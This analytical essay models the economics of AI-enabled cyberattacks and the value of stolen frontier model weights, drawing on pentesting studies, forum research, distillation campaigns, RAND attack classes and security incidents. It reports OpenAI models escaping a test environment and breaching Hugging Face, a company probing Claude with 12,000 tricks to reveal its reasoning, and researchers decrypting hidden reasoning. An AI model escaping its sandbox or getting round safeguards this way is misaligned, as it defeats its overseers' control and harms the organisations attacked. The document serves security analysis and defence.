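The gap in skill soon narrowed. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes a contest between ten professionals and several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. An agent called ARTEMIS came second overall, beating nine of the professionals. It found nine real flaws, and 82% of its reports were valid, but it missed some flaws that the humans found, according to Euronews (2025). An agent this skilled might not outperform a state's best hackers, but it could work on targets they have no time for.

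A state can have plenty of money and still lack skilled people. In the fixed-budget model, an extra person-month was worth about $520,000 to an attacker who paid $25,000 for it. Even a mediocre AI agent could therefore be valuable if it freed experts for harder work.

Anthropic disclosed a possible example in November 2025, when it reported that a state-linked group had used its model, Claude, in a campaign against about 30 organisations. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) discuss the report in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. By their account, the group used AI to run widely available hacking tools on a larger scale and didn't invent new methods. They cite a rebuttal that suggests the attempts often failed, and mention wider scepticism about the claimed gains in efficiency. They also note that AI companies generally don't publish the data behind such reports, and that security companies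 have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend.

Such a campaign could still be worthwhile if most attempts failed. If each of 30 attempts had an independent 5% chance of success, the group would have a 79% chance of getting into at least one organisation. At 10% per attempt, the chance would be 96%. However, attempts that use the same tools probably aren't independent, and in Lohn's model a few extra defences can offset a large increase in attempts. Outsiders would need to know how many people worked on the campaign, and for how long, to tell whether AI made each success cheaper.

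### Little change on criminal forums

If AI has made attacks much cheaper, criminals should be discussing AI and selling tools based on it. Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of this in 97,895 AI-related forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025. They read about 3,200 threads closely and later extended the data to July 2026.

They considered two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name taken from science fiction, a criminal could buy an automated gang and leave it to make money. In "Vibercrime", AI helps with coding and routine tasks, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same. They found small signs of both and little disruption. Skilled users saved time on ordinary programming, while beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts. Nobody was selling serious malware with a language model built in. Claude became a common coding tool on the forums after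 January 2026, but users often complained that they couldn't make money from what they had built with it.

The economic explanation is that these criminals already had cheap scripts, so a shortage of code wasn't holding them back. Much of the difficulty lay in managing customers, avoiding detection and getting paid. Allodi's work-averse attacker would also see no reason to pay for an AI model while his old exploit still earned enough.

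Safeguards in the models added to attackers' costs. From late 2024, forum users found that ways around them usually stopped working within a week. Heiding and colleagues had little trouble getting models to write phishing emails, which look much like legitimate ones. Safeguards therefore probably hinder some kinds of attack more than others.

AI was most useful in businesses that were already automated and earned little per victim, such as search-engine spam, fake social media accounts and romance scams. Competition in these businesses reduced returns, as expected from Herley's argument about prices. Some sellers of sexual conversations responded by offering fewer, more personal ones at higher prices, and advertised that customers would talk to a real person.

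The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it can't show what states or closed criminal groups do. People with a profitable method may also keep it to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that if the tools worked well, somebody would be selling them or offering guides. This argument is persuasive for small-time criminals but less so for organised fraud. Heiding and Lermen, who worked with Reuters journalists, report that scam compounds in Southeast Asia have forced captives to use language models on victims.

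### Defenders with the same tools

Models can also raise an attacker's costs. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 381 emails, and it detected 97% of the 363 phishing emails without flagging any of the 18 legitimate ones. If a filter stopped the same share of Klara's emails, her 54% click rate would fall to about 1.5%, and the cost of each click would rise from 7 cents to about $2.70.

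Testing the filter on eighteen legitimate emails is not enough to show that it is practical. The true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%. At that rate, someone who receives 100 legitimate emails a day would lose 15 of them. Heiding and Lermen add that attackers can test their emails on the same models and revise them until they pass. They favour checking who sent a message, because an honest email and a fraudulent one can contain the same words.

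Defenders can use AI to search for software flaws before attackers do. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and fixed it before release. But finding a flaw cheaply doesn't help if nobody fixes it. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws in the Chrome extensions, only one developer replied and fixed the problem.

### Firms once too small to attack

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, worry most about "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. In a UK government survey, 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second check besides the password), and 19% had trained staff in security in the past year.

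Firms that spent little on security may have been acting reasonably. Murphy and Stone argue that vulnerable firms always far outnumbered skilled attackers, and that many firms were safe because attacking them wasn't worth anyone's time. If AI reduces the labour needed for each attack, these firms lose that protection even if their own security stays the same.

The fixed-budget model shows how this could happen. With 100 person-months, the attacker left the $5 million target alone because the two larger ones paid better. If AI lets each person do three times as much, he has the equivalent of 300 person-months. He then spends about 12 of them on the $5 million target, because they would earn him less if he spent them on the larger ones, and he has a 21% chance of breaking in.

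The forum evidence suggests that this hadn't happened on a large scale among ordinary criminals by mid-2026. Murphy and Stone's argument also depends on small firms having something attackers can turn into money, which AI doesn't guarantee. But firms that wait for attacks to increase before improving their security may have little time to catch up. Murphy and Stone observe that companies tend to raise their security spending only after a successful attack. Surnow's 2026 figure for how soon attackers can exploit a newly disclosed flaw is 1.5 days. At that speed, a firm that installs every update on the last day of a two-week deadline is exposed for more than 12 days each time.

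## What a stolen frontier model is worth to an attacker

There is no public market for stolen frontier models, so an estimate of V, the extractable value, has to start from what the thief could do instead. He could train his own model. He could wait for an open model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Or he could use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rational thief pays no more for stolen weights than the cheapest of these would cost him, counting delay as a cost:

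V ≤ the lowest available K + w × t

K is the cost of an alternative, t is how many months later it provides the ability, and w is what a month's use is worth to the attacker after he has paid to run the model. V is lower still if the ability isn't worth that much to him.

### What training would cost

Developers rarely publish what they spend on training. The best-known figure is $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It estimates that two American models from the summer of 2025 took far more: 20 times as many for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 150 times as many for xAI's Grok 4. At DeepSeek's price per operation, those training runs would have cost about $110 million and $850 million.

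Both results are rough. Epoch AI marks its computing figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, and the cost of one run leaves out failed runs, experiments and salaries. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it excludes the cost of data they say the company took from other models. A range of $100 million to $1 billion is therefore reasonable for a single run in 2025, but low for a newcomer's total spending.

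The cost of matching a given model also falls quickly. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released less than six months after GPT-5, scored almost as well on Epoch AI's index with about an eleventh of the computing. At DeepSeek's price, that much computing would cost about $10 million. The amount OpenAI spent on GPT-5's weights would therefore soon overstate their value to a thief.

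The developer's revenue is an even worse guide to what the stolen weights are worth. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion, but a thief who copies the weights gets none of the customers or data centres that produce this income. Cloutier and colleagues also think two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for, which limits what a thief could charge for the same work.

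### Waiting for an open model

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's, the lag is six months.

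A four-month lag is probably too low an estimate for a thief's purposes. The average gap in scores was eight points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by ability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026. However, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier.

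Suppose a month's use of a frontier model is worth $20 million to a thief, and the stolen model becomes worthless to him once an open model catches up. The table shows how the value of the weights depends on when he starts using them.

| Thief's first use of the model | Four-month lag | Six-month lag | Eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before release | $140 million | $180 million | $220 million |
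| On release | $80 million | $120 million | $160 million |
| One month later | $60 million | $100 million | $140 million |
| Two months later | $40 million | $80 million | $120 million |
| Four months later | 0 | $40 million | $80 million |

Each month of delay costs the attacker $20 million, which is a quarter of the weights' release-day value if open models lag by four months and an eighth if they lag by eight. The first month of delay costs a larger share if open models close the gap gradually. If the stolen model's advantage shrinks evenly to nothing over four months, the weights are worth $40 million on release day and lose 44% of that value in the first month.

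The next open model may take longer than the average lag to arrive, or its developer may decide not to publish it. The few companies that make the best open models can't rely on waiting, because they would have to develop the next one themselves.

### Methods and code

Stolen training methods can stay useful after the stolen model is out of date, because they help the thief train his next one. If they cut the computing he needs by 30%, they save him $30 million on a $100 million training run and $300 million on a $1 billion run. They save nothing for a thief who has no chips to train with. The advantage lasts until he would have worked out the methods himself or somebody publishes them. There is no public data on how long that takes, so the methods are even harder to value than the weights.

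### What makes a stolen model hard to use

The thief needs chips to run the model, but how much this matters depends on what he wants to do with it. American developers don't disclose how large their models are, but Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at about a trillion parameters. A model that size takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting 16 such chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $23,000 a month, so a small group of hackers could afford to run one copy. A company that wanted to serve millions of customers, or to use thousands of copies as researchers, would need far more chips, and some countries can't easily buy them.

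The weights also run inside the developer's own software, which may be written for chips the thief doesn't have. If he copies only the weights, he has to rebuild that software, and in the example above each month of that work costs him $20 million.

Selling the model is harder than using it. A buyer will want proof that the weights are genuine, and once he has a copy he can resell it for less than the thief charges. If any buyer publishes the weights, the price falls to nothing. A thief who instead sells access to the model risks exposure, because customers may recognise its answers. A company that faces a 10% chance of losing $300 million in fines, lost business and sanctions should subtract $30 million from V.

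### What raises the value

Some models have no close substitute because their developers withhold them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Anyone who wanted these models' abilities immediately would need the weights or an insider's access. Epoch AI acknowledges that withheld models also make its lag estimate too short, because it can only compare models with public test results.

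A private copy also lets its user work in secret. Anthropic reports that a group it links to Russian espionage used ordinary Claude models to build malware, run phishing operations and sort stolen data. Because the group worked through Anthropic's servers, Anthropic could identify more than 20 organisations the group was targeting and shut the activity down. An intelligence service would pay something for a model it could use without being watched or cut off.

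The weights would also help an attacker find flaws in the deployed model. According to Anthropic, one company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different trick to make it reveal its reasoning, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. With the weights, the company could have tried millions of tricks on its own machines without alerting anyone.

A company or state that builds AI can also use a stolen model to speed up its own research. If it spends $100 million a month on research and gets 10% more out of that money with the stolen model than with the best model it already has, the gain is $10 million a month. Finally, the weights would show how far ahead a rival is. This information could influence a government's decisions about its own AI programme, but it is very hard to price.

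### Distillation as a scalable alternative

A half-copied set of weights is of little use, so someone who steals weights gets almost everything or almost nothing. Distillation gives the attacker a gradual gain, because each exchange with the stronger model provides a little more training data. The same network of accounts can also collect data from several developers' models. Distillation is a mixed attack in the sense used earlier, because many buyers share the set-up cost but the fees for each exchange still add up.

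Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The first three rows of the table come from that post, and the rest from Anthropic's September report.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three |
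| Moonshot | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million | |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in ten days |
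| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |

The rows in the table aren't fully comparable. Some of the exchanges were questions from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers, which Anthropic says the companies secretly passed to Claude. Most of Zhipu's exchanges were for cleaning up reasoning it had already collected. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes an earlier accusation against Alibaba, involving 28.8 million exchanges and more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the table's, so the counts can't be added together.

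Attackers should switch between targets if the targets are substitutes, and the shared infrastructure makes switching easy. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Zhipu gave up on the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's best public model, and moved to an older Claude model and another developer's model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

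OpenAI reported similar activity in February, when it told Congress that DeepSeek was using new, disguised methods to get around its defences, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes an effort to extract the hidden reasoning the company's models produce before they answer. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over two days in July, and related activity from more than 15,000 users. That is about four requests per user, few enough for each account to look harmless. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that the company didn't say how many of the requests succeeded.

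By November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

All these counts come from companies that compete with the ones they accuse, and Anthropic also campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Moonshot has denied making Kimi K3 by distillation and that China has rejected the wider claims. The American agencies support the companies, but their advisory contains at least one error. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 was out by then, and the first versions of R1 and V3 were older than both. The agencies may have meant later versions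 of V3, but their dates would still be wrong.

### What copying transfers

Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, including gains in biology and cyber skills even when few of the exchanges were about either. It also says the original model's safeguards don't carry over to the copy.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a more specific test, in which OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's work in coding and defensive security. It trained one copy on the stronger model's exact reasoning and the other on only what ordinary users see, including summaries of the reasoning. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the first copy usually did better at cyber tasks after initial training. After further training, it did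 better only when both copies could use the largest amount of computing tested, and did worse when they had less. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to help the developer somewhat, but a distiller can still learn from the visible answers. Both copies were trained on the stronger model's work, so the test doesn't show how much of its ability distillation transfers overall.

Independent researchers have shown that distillers could recover the hidden reasoning. They gave encrypted reasoning from leading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to weaker models from the same companies, which wrote it out in plain text, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of their paper. The method stopped working after they reported it. In OpenAI's own tests, a similar attack succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

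Outside evidence on the quality of the copies is indirect. Just Security argues that engineering alone doesn't explain the apparent efficiency of Chinese models. This is plausible but doesn't show how much distillation contributed. Open models' weaker results on private tests suggest that they match some of the closed models' abilities less well than public scores imply. Epoch AI attributes this to open developers tuning their models harder for the public tests, but distilling the most popular skills could produce the same pattern.

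Distillation lowers the ceiling on V even if the copy is imperfect. Nobody has published what a campaign costs, but at a hypothetical ten cents per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million would cost about $15 million. Suppose that gives a thief an equivalent model two months later than theft would, and that training one himself would take six months:

| Alternative | Money | Delay | Total cost at $20 million a month |
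|---|---|---|---|
| Train his own model | $110 million | Six months | $230 million |
| Wait for an open model | 0 | Four months | $80 million |
| Distil | $15 million | Two months | $55 million |

An attacker should pay at most $55 million for the weights. If the developer blocks distillation completely, that limit rises to $80 million, and it may rise further if open models were relying on distillation to keep up. Better protection against distillation can therefore make the weights more attractive to steal, so a developer that improves it may also need to improve its security against theft.

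### Criminals, rivals and states

The table applies these calculations to three kinds of thief. The lags come from the measurements above, except the state's 12-month upper bound, which allows for a withheld model. The other inputs are invented unless otherwise noted.

| | Criminal group | Rival company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a month's private use | Close to 0 | $20 million | $100 million |
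| Gain from use | Close to 0 | $55 million to $160 million | $600 million to $1.2 billion |
| Ransom | $0.5 million to $2 million | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost of exposure | Ignored | $30 million | Ignored |
| V | $0.5 million to $2 million | $25 million to $130 million | $600 million to $1.2 billion |

Criminals have cheaper ways to use a good model. One attacker in Anthropic's September report used an AI access key stolen from a victim to run further attacks for about three weeks. Criminals can also download open models and strip their safeguards. A criminal group would probably do best to demand a ransom for not publishing the weights. Suppose it asks for $20 million, slightly more than Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid. At the 2.6% confirmed payment rate in Clop's campaign, the demand is worth about $0.5 million on average, or $2 million at a more generous 10%. An AI developer has a further reason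 to refuse, since it can't check that the thieves have deleted every copy.

Even $2 million is well below the $6.3 million that the dedicated team in the earlier example needed to break even, and an AI developer is probably harder to break into than that team's target. Criminals may still attack AI developers for the same things they want from any other company. Anthropic observed that extortionists who get into a network usually go straight to the databases to look for customer data.

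A rival company can use the weights directly, but its estimate depends the most on the law. If the chance of losing $300 million rises from 10% to 50%, the expected cost of exposure is $150 million, and the theft is worthwhile only near the top of the range. A company whose government tolerates or encourages the theft has much less to fear. The American agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns, but that doesn't mean it directed them, and distillation carries smaller penalties than breaking in.

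Foreign courts can do little to punish a state. A state can also use things that other attackers would find hard to exploit, such as withheld cyber abilities, flaws in models that a foreign government relies on, and knowledge of a rival's progress. A state with chips and researchers gains much more from each month's lead than one without them. The $100 million a month is a guess that could easily be ten times too high or too low. At $10 million a month, V would still be $60 million to $120 million, at least 30 times what the weights are worth to the criminal group.

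## What the models predict for a few frontier AI developers

Most internet users escape targeted attacks because there are far too many of them for attackers to work on one at a time. Frontier AI developers don't have this protection because they are few and well known, and a state might value one set of weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacker doesn't need to search for targets, so Mallory, the textbook attacker who works on one victim until he gets in, becomes realistic again. A government with 1,000 skilled hackers could assign 100 of them to each of ten developers.

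Mallory still has limits, because his people could be working on other targets and a model loses value while he is trying to steal it. The most capable attackers don't seek profit, so V here means the most a government would give up to have the weights.

### RAND's five classes of attack

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies. The report sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC), each covering operations up to roughly the size in the table.

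| Class | Team | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure (insiders have access instead, but far less money) |
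| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100 people with varied skills, including spying and physical operations | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by leading states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND revised the report in June 2024 and lists changes only to the acknowledgments, the formatting and an appendix. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five definitions unchanged and applies them to the theft of training methods and design know-how.

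The budgets are round numbers based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed more about the capabilities of states than those of criminals. OC4's budget comes to $100,000 per person for the year, a third of the $300,000 implied by the earlier assumption of $25,000 per person-month. States may manage on less because they have already paid for their tools. RAND notes that one more attack costs them much less than it would cost someone starting from nothing. In the single-target model, the fixed cost F is then close to zero, and the break-even value B is lower for a state than for a criminal group attacking the same company.

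### A billion-dollar prize

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's weights are worth $1 billion to an attacker. At the most profitable level of effort, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − B/V, where B is the break-even value and V is what the weights are worth to the attacker. To hold that chance to 50%, the developer has to raise B to $500 million. At $25,000 per person-month, that means lowering the success rate λ to 0.00005, which makes the developer 400 times as hard to break into as the earlier target with a λ of 0.02. Even then, the attacker does best by spending $347 million, enough to employ 1,000 people for about 14 months.

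Few attackers can spend that much on one target. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on all its cyber operations. An attacker with a smaller budget, M, can buy M/c units of effort. Since B = c/λ, his chance of success if he spends it all is

1 − exp(−M/B)

The table compares attackers who all value the weights at $1 billion but have different budgets. To limit an attacker with a $10 million budget to a 50% chance of success, the developer needs a break-even value of $14.4 million, about 1/35 of what it needs against an attacker with an unlimited budget.

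| Break-even value | Best spending with no limit | Chance of success with no limit | Chance with $10 million (OC4) | Chance with $1 million (OC3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 million | $8.4 million | 99.9% | 99.9% | 55% |
| $25 million | $92 million | 97.5% | 33% | 4% |
| $100 million | $230 million | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| $368 million | $368 million | 63% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| $500 million | $347 million | 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
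| $900 million | $95 million | 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OC5 attackers belong in the "no limit" columns, because their $1 billion budget is more than anyone should spend to steal the weights. Even in the first row, an OC2 attacker's $10,000 buys only a 0.8% chance of success, and an OC1 attacker's $1,000 buys 0.08%. Most criminal groups in OC3 would attack only in the first row, because they could get at most about $2 million for the weights.

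The $10 million limit applies to one operation, and RAND thinks the top states can each run more than 100 operations of this kind a year. At a break-even value of $500 million, a single operation would have a 2% chance of success, while a state that ran ten against the same developer would have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once.

Time can limit an attacker as much as money can. If open models will catch up in six months, a team of 1,000 people can put in only 6,000 person-months before the weights lose their value, which gives it a 26% chance of success at the same break-even value. But a team that gets in late can stay and copy the next model, so a state may want lasting access more than any single set of weights.

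The 50% target is easier to meet under the ratio form of the success function, where a break-even value of $250 million is enough. Nobody has measured which form fits attacks on AI developers, or what their break-even values are. The dollar figures therefore show how the variables are related and are not a spending target.

### More security can attract more effort

In the table, an attacker with unlimited money spends more as the developer improves its security, until the break-even value reaches $368 million. If real developers are well below that level, better security should lead states to spend more on attacking them. An OC4 attacker, however, soon reaches its $10 million limit and can't spend more in response to further improvements.

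We can't test this prediction from the public record, because nobody outside the attacking governments knows how much effort they put in before and after a developer improved its security. The record suggests that cheap methods still work. Attackers have got into AI companies through poisoned software and stolen credentials, methods that experts rated as feasible even for OC1 attackers, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Expensive methods may also work, but developers are less likely to notice them.

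### The least protected developer

If several developers have models that are close substitutes, an attacker needs to steal only one of them. Suppose three developers have break-even values of $500 million, $200 million and $50 million. The first copy is worth $1 billion to the attacker, and a second is worth nothing. He does best by spending $150 million on the weakest developer, and he succeeds 95% of the time. The strongest developer could double its break-even value without changing his chance of getting an equivalent model. To reduce that chance to 50%, all three developers need a break-even value of $500 million.

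Developers' security seems to differ enough for this to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. But commitments are a poor measure of security, and outsiders can't rank the developers well enough to check whether attackers choose the weakest.

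The best evidence comes from distillation, where Zhipu's staff reportedly moved to models they thought had weaker safeguards, as the prediction implies. But switching accounts is easy, whereas a team that has spent a year inside one company's network would lose most of that work by moving to another.

### Suppliers shared by many developers

A supplier can be worth attacking even if none of its customers are. Suppose five developers hold different secrets, each worth $200 million to an attacker. Each developer has a break-even value of $500 million, below which an attack loses money, so he should attack none of them. If one supplier has access to all five secrets and is equally hard to break into, it is worth $1 billion to him. At his most profitable level of effort, he has a 50% chance of success. To deter him, the supplier would need to be twice as secure as its customers, with a break-even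 value of $1 billion.

Attackers broke into several AI suppliers in 2026. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that in one breach a well-known, financially motivated group took billing information and access credentials. In the other, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through its cloud provider and obtained datasets and customer data. The software company Notion then told some of its customers that the breaches had affected them too.

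UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the first attackers also reached partly built AI models in some cases. That is closer to weight theft than most publicly known incidents, but the article doesn't say whose models they were or how capable they were.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes how attackers stole prompts, the instructions that customers send to a model, from three other companies that host AI models. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many hosts, responded by removing 125 connections from its list of those it describes as keeping no customer data.

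These cases fit the prediction that shared suppliers attract attacks, but they don't show that anyone attacked a supplier to reach a frontier developer. Thieves can sell billing records and credentials whatever the victim's business.

### Cheaper labour for attackers

If AI makes each unit of an attacker's effort ten times cheaper and security stays the same, the break-even value also drops to a tenth of what it was. In the central example, it falls from $500 million to $50 million. The attacker's chance of success rises from 50% to 95% with unlimited money, from 2% to 18% with $10 million, and from 0.2% to 2% with $1 million, which is the chance a $10 million attacker had before.

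In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills without their usual safeguards. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites unnamed people who said a talented hacker would typically need a couple of weeks. If that means 80 hours of work and the models took eight hours, they were ten times as fast.

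They weren't necessarily ten times cheaper. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reports that the company's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, and neither article gives the cost of the computing. The breach shows that AI agents can break into a real AI company, whereas most earlier tests used practice systems. It isn't evidence about how attackers choose targets, because nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face.

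Lower labour costs should also make smaller developers worth attacking. If the break-even value is $30 million, a developer whose secrets are worth $20 million isn't worth attacking. If AI cuts labour costs by two-thirds, the break-even value falls to $10 million, and the attacker should spend about $7 million for a 50% chance of success.

Individual employees become cheaper to attack as well. If a company has 5,000 staff, spending an hour of minimum-wage work on each costs about $36,000, while sending each an AI-written email for four cents costs $200. The saving makes little difference to a state with $10 million, but it lets an OC2 attacker with $10,000 approach everyone at the company. If each employee has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the attacker a password, he almost certainly gets at least one, but he still has to get from that employee's account to something valuable.

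I don't know of a public case in which cheaper AI labour clearly explains why someone chose to attack a smaller developer or its staff. The Hugging Face breach shows that such attacks are feasible, and criminals may take time to adopt them.

### Mass attacks that reach developers

An AI developer that faces a few dedicated attackers can also be hit by mass attacks. In May 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP put malicious code into TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces. TanStack gets more than 177 million downloads a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The malware stole passwords and keys from programmers' computers, regardless of who employed them. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the campaign compromised more than 170 software packages on the same day.

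The malware reached two employees' devices at OpenAI and took credentials from code repositories those employees could access. OpenAI reports in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it found no theft of other code or intellectual property, and no later misuse of the credentials. After an earlier supply-chain incident, OpenAI had started introducing settings that would have blocked the malicious package, but these two devices didn't have them yet. A dedicated attacker would have had to find those devices, which the mass attacker did not need to do.

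Mistral, a French AI developer, lost more. TeamPCP claimed to have copied 5 gigabytes of internal code from about 450 of its repositories. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised its code management system but said the stolen code wasn't part of its core repositories, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026). The group asked $25,000 for the files and offered to delete them if Mistral paid. When Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* appeared, nobody had independently verified the files' contents.

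TeamPCP wanted about a person-month's pay, far less than access could be worth to a state. In the central example, if a foothold doubles the success rate of an attacker with $10 million to spend, the attacker's chance of stealing the weights rises from 2% to 3.9%, which makes the foothold worth about $19 million to them. Perhaps the files gave no useful access, or the group didn't know any buyers who could use them. The case supports the claim that mass attacks reach AI developers and that the attackers try to sell what they find, but it doesn't show that a better-resourced attacker bought anything.

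### Insiders and stolen know-how

An employee of the developer can save an attacker a lot of effort. If an OC4 attacker spends $2 million of his $10 million on a bribe, and the employee's help makes the remaining $8 million ten times as productive, his chance of success rises from 2% to 15%. Experts consulted for both RAND reports were very concerned about insiders, and workshop participants for the 2026 report consistently named human intelligence, such as bribery and loose talk, as the greatest threat.

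The best-documented insider case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. He uploaded confidential files about its AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He was still working there in December 2023, seven months after the last upload. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. That August, a judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

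The case therefore shows an insider stealing for commercial reasons, but doesn't establish that a state recruited him. He received a sentence of one day less than a year. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities linked to him. In Schechter and Smith's model, a short sentence does little to deter an insider, but sanctions raise the cost to companies that might hire him.

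A second accusation came from Elon Musk's company xAI, which said OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. It shouldn't count as a confirmed theft by a rival, because a judge dismissed the case in June 2026, finding that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take the secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

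In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from an employee forum. He didn't reach the systems where the company built its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI believed he was acting alone and had no known ties to a foreign government. If so, the attack belongs in one of RAND's lowest classes. But Fortune (2024) reports that it led one employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, to warn the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

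In most of these cases, attackers took know-how, code or customer data but are not known to have copied a frontier model's weights. They may have taken what was easiest to reach. Weights fill large files that a developer can keep on a few guarded machines, whereas employees need to discuss methods and keep code on their computers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some valuable methods. In the fixed-budget model, an attacker with a month to work compares λV for each asset, so he may go after methods first even if the weights are worth more.

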